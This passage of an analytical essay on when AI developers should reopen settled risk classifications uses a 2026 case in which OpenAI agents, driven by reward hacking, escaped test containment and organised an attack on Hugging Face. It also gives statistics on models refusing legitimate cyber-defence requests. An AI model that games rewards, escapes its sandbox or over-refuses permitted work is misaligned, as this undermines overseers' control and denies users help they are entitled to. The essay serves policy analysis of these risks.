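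An incident trigger also depends on what counts as an incident. If harmless near misses count, the o1 case could have triggered a reassessment in September 2024. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, would go further and reassess during the task. He thinks a long-running task can create new risks and that each change should prompt a fresh look at the model's abilities and tools (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Software could do some of this, but staff couldn't do it by hand for tens of thousands of agents.

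### What people could have known at the time

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's wording varies on this point. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

Experts also differ on how surprising the incident was. Security specialists told Axios, in *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, but one of the outside investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions are reasonable, because an escape was foreseeable from the o1 case onward, but very few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company to learn about a scoring rule that OpenAI wasn't using.

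False alarms are another reason for caution. Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI runs a million agents a month and one in 10,000 does something strange. Staff would soon ignore a rule that reopened a classification for each of those 100 cases. An agent reaching the internet from an environment designed to prevent it is a much more specific signal. The team that saw this in May needed only to report that a condition the tests relied on no longer held, not to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

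By that standard, OpenAI had good reason to reopen the risk classification in late May and very strong reason by 5 July. Blaming the company for not doing so in February is much less fair.

### Whether containment was the real problem

Many security experts see the incident as a failure of containment. Experts interviewed by Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) likewise points to poorly isolated infrastructure and agents with too much access. On this view, reward hacking was still only a nuisance, and OpenAI just needed better containment.

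The objection is partly right. Without a route to the internet, the agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face, however strong their tendency to cheat. Stricter isolation also protects against dangers that nobody has classified yet.

How strong containment needs to be depends on what its builders expect it to contain. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Researchers needed agents to install software, and a connected package service was acceptable if the worst likely outcome was an invalid score, but it was a poor choice for persistent agents that could find unknown flaws and share them. The containment was weak partly because the risk classification of reward hacking was out of date.

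The repairs in early July support this reading. OpenAI rebuilt the package service, blocked the route it knew about and removed the shared credentials. Agents got back on the internet by another route less than two days after the new service came online. Staff had fixed a particular fault without reconsidering what kind of attacker they faced.

OpenAI's later experiments also show that containment wasn't the only thing that mattered. When it ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Containment also can't fully protect against agents that customers deliberately connect to the internet. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior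 that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

A developer who reopened the record in May might still have decided that stricter isolation was the most urgent safeguard. The review would have given staff a reason to disconnect the package service before the July tests, even if nobody yet knew how to train the model not to cheat.

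## What it costs to leave a harm settled and what it costs to reopen it

A review of reward hacking in May 2026 would have taken some of OpenAI's staff away from other work and might have delayed its July tests. It might also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But reward hacking was one of many settled harms the company could have reviewed that month. A developer can err by leaving an outdated classification in place, or by spending staff time and restricting users over a classification that was already right.

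### A rule for one harm

A simple rule is to reopen a classification when

*p* × *L* > *C* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the classification is out of date, *L* is the loss a review would avoid if it is, *C* is the cost of the review, and *R* is the expected cost of any needless restriction that follows. Suppose *p* is 5%, *L* is $10 million, *C* is $100,000 and *R* is zero (these figures are invented). The expected benefit, *pL*, is $500,000, five times the cost, so the developer should reopen the classification. With the other figures unchanged, the review would be worth its cost at any *p* above 1%.

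*L* is usually much smaller than the whole harm. If a fraud costs its victims $40 million a year and better safeguards could prevent a quarter of that, *L* is $10 million. If the criminals would move to a rival's model, *L* may be close to zero.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they tighten the safeguards in one out of ten cases where the classification is still right, and each such mistake costs honest users $2 million. *R* is then 0.95 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $190,000. The developer should still reopen, since the expected cost of leaving the harm settled is $500,000 and that of reopening it is $290,000, but the break-even chance rises from 1% to about 3%.

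In practice nobody can defend a figure as precise as 5%. Staff might agree only that the chance is between 0.5% and 20%, which puts the expected benefit between $50,000 and $2 million, leaving needless restrictions aside. Reopening loses $50,000 on average if the chance is 0.5%, while leaving the harm settled forgoes an average net benefit of $1.9 million if it is 20%. So the developer should reopen unless there is good reason to think the chance is near the bottom of the range. This uncertainty favors a review when reviews cost little, but a developer that was equally uncertain about every harm would have to review them all.

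Whether anyone can correct the mistake later matters as much as the odds. Suppose the $10 million loss builds up evenly over a year, and investigators would notice the fraud and stop it after three months anyway. A review now would avoid only $2.5 million, for an expected benefit of $125,000. That barely covers the cost of the review and doesn't cover the $190,000 for needless restrictions. With an engineered pathogen, nobody can correct the mistake later, so the whole loss counts.

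The rule is also little help in deciding whether to review potential catastrophes, because the answer can depend on probabilities that no test can tell apart. A one in 10,000 chance of avoiding a $10 billion loss is worth $1 million, which easily justifies a review, but a one in ten million chance is worth only $1,000, which doesn't. A developer is probably better off reviewing such harms on a schedule. A needless restriction is easier to undo than a catastrophe, since a developer can lift the restriction within weeks, but that doesn't help a hospital whose network was breached in the meantime because a model refused to help defend it.

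### Forty harms and six releases

A developer with 40 settled harms and six model releases a year would conduct 240 reviews a year if it reopened every harm at each release. At $100,000 each, the reviews would cost $24 million a year. If each took one person two weeks, they would occupy about ten people full time.

The obvious answer is a cheap first screen, which in this example costs $2,000 and might consist of one simulated misuse and a check of the recorded assumptions. Suppose that 12 of the 240 classifications (5%) are out of date, that each of those carries an avoidable loss of $10 million, and that the screen wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

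| | Review everything | Screen that catches 80% | Screen that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews a year | 240 | About 32 | About 34 |
| Cost of screens and reviews | $24 million | $3.7 million | $3.8 million |
| Outdated classifications missed | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Avoidable losses from the misses | 0 | $24 million | $12 million |
| Total | $24 million | $27.7 million | $15.8 million |

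The screen that catches 80% of outdated classifications saves about $20 million in review costs, but its misses cost $24 million, so reviewing everything is better. On these figures, a screen is worth having only if it catches at least 83%. The threshold is lower if the typical loss is smaller, as it would be for many lesser harms.

A screen is also likely to miss the same thing every time. If it tests single phishing messages but the danger comes from whole campaigns, it would probably miss that danger at all six releases in a year. Fully reviewing every harm once every two years, whatever the screens show, would add 20 reviews a year at a cost of $2 million, but it would limit how long such a miss could last.

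### How familiar warnings stop counting

When a harm is settled, the staff and testing that might reveal a change tend to shift to other harms. After OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, nothing obliged it to keep publishing persuasion results. If nobody runs a test for two years, a bad result in the third is also hard to interpret, because there is no recent score to compare it with. Staffing changes are harder to observe from outside. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, so the report is weak evidence that staff moved to other work.

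The evidence on warning signs is much better and comes from spaceflight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for erosion by hot gas. From 1981 onward, engineers kept finding eroded O-rings after flights. They studied the damage and concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and the shuttle flew again. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

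The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision, describes a gradual process leading to disaster that she calls the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains this as people redefining an anomaly, little by little, as normal. In Vaughan's account, the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, so a safety team that follows all of its own procedures could go wrong in the same way.

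NASA even reclassified the joint in December 1982 as one without a dependable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Managers then waived the requirement for a backup, and flights continued. The stricter label achieved very little because it didn't require anyone to stop flying or fix the joint.

Nobody properly examined the flights together, either. The presidential commission on the accident found that O-rings showed heat damage on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every colder launch. Someone who considered each damaged seal separately and ignored the undamaged ones could easily miss the link with temperature.

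Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia to another known problem. The shuttle's external fuel tank was not supposed to shed foam or debris, yet debris damaged more than 300 heat-resistant tiles on the first flight in 1981, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concludes that foam may have come off on every mission. On about 10% of the flights with usable evidence, it came off the left bipod ramp, a piece of foam near where the tank joined the orbiter. On Columbia's last flight, foam from that ramp broke off 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing. The orbiter disintegrated on its return, killing seven more people.

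A few days later the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar-sized piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said, as Vaughan recounts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". It also found that the agency didn't fully understand why the foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. NASA's confidence rested largely on shuttles having come home safely, which is poor evidence because even ten harmless strikes in a row would be compatible with a 26% chance of disaster at each one.

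We study O-rings and foam because they destroyed two shuttles. The shuttle had many other anomalies that never hurt anyone, so these two accidents can't show how many reviews NASA would have wasted by reopening every familiar fault. But AI developers have less reason than NASA had to be reassured by a harmless record. The foam hazard stayed roughly the same from year to year, so earlier flights were at least some evidence about later ones. A model's harmless cheating last year is weaker evidence about how a more capable successor will behave.

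Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation keep information from the people who need it without anyone intending to hide it. The idea fits AI developers well. In July 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not know what one of their own teams had seen in May.

Treating a harm as settled also delays its safeguards. If a safeguard takes four months to build, a developer who starts at the first sign of trouble may finish after the ability it guards against has doubled. The alternative is to stop work while engineers build the safeguard, as OpenAI did.

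### What the catching up cost OpenAI

Reaching a judgement was the quick part. OpenAI based its warning of 7 August about Astra on expert assessments and on evaluations from "the past few days". Acting on that judgement, and on the Hugging Face incident, took far longer. OpenAI described the measures on 18 August:

- It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume.
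- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.
- It held back a significant number of Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements, moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.
- It expanded monitoring, at a cost of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is the running of a model, as distinct from adjusting it in training).

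The last figure, a 20% overhead, applies only to monitored inference. If monitored inference takes up 30% of a company's computing, the overhead adds 6% to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) is therefore misleading when it equates the overhead with giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. OpenAI hasn't published what share of its computing is monitored inference, and it says the overhead varies a good deal between workloads. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

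*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. OpenAI paused again after a misconfigured server gave a model in training limited internet access on 20 September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases.

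OpenAI has given no figures for any of this, and has written only of "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to InfoCom, it later said that the pause had hurt it competitively and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A developer that suspects its rivals will not pause has a reason to avoid any review that might require it to do so.

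Only part of that bill is a cost of reopening the harm. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a cost of having left reward hacking settled, and it would pay for 40 to 150 of the hypothetical $100,000 reviews. Some of the engineering was also rushed repair that OpenAI could have done earlier without stopping its research. The monitoring is a cost of reopening, because a developer that reviewed the harm in good time would have had to pay for it too. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the incident, so outsiders can't divide the total precisely.

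### Honest users who are refused

A stricter classification also hurts customers when the developer responds by refusing more requests. This is clearest in security work, because defenders have to discuss attacks in much the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests made to three AI models during an American competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

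| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed those mentions from the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too, as the spies in Anthropic's GTG-1002 case did when they posed as a security firm.

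A person can reword a refused request, but an agent working alone may fail. If refusals occur independently at the rates in the table, an agent that has to analyse malware and then harden the system gets through both steps without a refusal 37% of the time.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more or less. The researchers also identified refusals by matching phrases and counted vague answers as refusals. More importantly for the rule, they didn't compare the same model before and after a developer tightened its safeguards, so the 12.2% doesn't measure what any particular reopening costs.

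More recently, Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help investigate the July break-in, so staff had to switch to an openly available model, which delayed their response, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. Cisco sells security products and wants customers to control their own safeguards, but the incident is a fair example of its point. Government restrictions can also hinder defenders. When the Trump administration restricted Anthropic in June 2026, dozens of security leaders warned that American cyber defences might suffer, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports.

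When attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate safeguard refuses come from honest users. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a stricter filter refuses 60% of attackers' requests and 12% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 60 from attackers and about 12,000 from honest users, or about 200 honest requests for every attacker's request it stops. The filter might still be worthwhile if each of those 60 could lead to an attack that shuts down a hospital, but it isn't if the attackers then turn to a model without safeguards.

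Developers can refuse fewer legitimate requests by checking who is asking. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology firm WWT, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax refusals for vetted defenders while still blocking things like ransomware, and that some applicants got approval within a business day. But vetting that starts during an attack comes too late, and thieves can steal a vetted customer's access keys. A developer that reopens a classification should therefore estimate how many legitimate requests it will refuse, then count how many it actually refuses afterwards.

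### When revision loosens the rules

Developers' revisions of their own safety frameworks suggest that reviewers who reopen a classification are at least as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

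Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision, which existed for eight of the twelve pairs. In those eight, developers did not fully identify 64% of material changes. They didn't mention 30% at all, and for another 34% they named only the general area or left out the direction of the change. The share not fully identified was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings.

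Some of the unannounced changes directly affect reopening. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its numerical trigger for testing. It also removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention the removal of that commitment. OpenAI's list of changes for 2025 omitted the provision that smaller models made from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its capability levels, but in one of them it replaced a doubling of the pace of research with the vaguer standard of substantial acceleration.

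The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. With these included, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. Every commitment has equal weight, so deleting a promise to pause counts the same as softening a promise to publish. The 64% figure excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

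A weakness of the method is that Claude models did the first coding and all the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who had written the coding rules. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, although the overall pattern held. I trust the direction of these results more than the exact percentages.

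Zhu also did not judge whether each weakening was a mistake. Anthropic had a decent reason for testing every six months instead of every three, and a null result in a biology trial might justify looser safeguards. But a developer that reopens a classification under commercial pressure can convince itself that a lower one is justified, and outsiders may not find out. Applying the rule therefore means subtracting from *L* the chance that a review makes things worse.

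### Who should be able to demand a review

For now, the company mostly makes this decision itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These people know the models best, but the company pays for the review while others suffer most of the harm. Suppose the company would bear only 2% of the $10 million loss, through lawsuits and lost customers. A 5% chance of avoiding the loss is then worth $500,000 to society but only $10,000 to the company, so a purely self-interested company would not spend $100,000 on a review.

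That is a good reason to let other people ask for a classification to be reopened, starting with employees, who are likely to see a failed assumption before anyone else. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted pictures of the damaged wing, but managers never obtained them. An employee who reports that agents have reached the internet from a closed environment should be able to require a screen and a written answer without first proving that the old classification is wrong.

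Outside evaluators, banks, other developers and charities such as the IWF also hold evidence that a developer lacks. Giving all of them the power to order a full review would invite abuse by rivals and campaigners. Giving them the right to request a screen would be much cheaper. At $2,000 each, 500 screens would cost $1 million, and the developer could reject repeat requests that contain no new evidence. A regulator is better suited to hold the power to order a full review against the developer's wishes, because it answers to the public and can keep information confidential.

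Seeing the result of a review matters as much as asking for one. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and justify the changes. Signatories of the EU Code must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that a developer can satisfy both duties without listing each commitment it has altered, and proposes requiring a list that says whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment. Both duties cover only the frameworks, so a developer could still loosen its classification of a harm outside them, such as ordinary fraud, without telling anyone.

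The same kind of list would work for individual harms. A developer could publish the old and new classification, the date, the main reason and any safeguard it had added or removed, and give only the regulator the test results and attack details that would help criminals. A developer that must announce every review may hold fewer of them, so it should also have to publish the date of the last review for each harm, including the harms it has chosen not to reopen.
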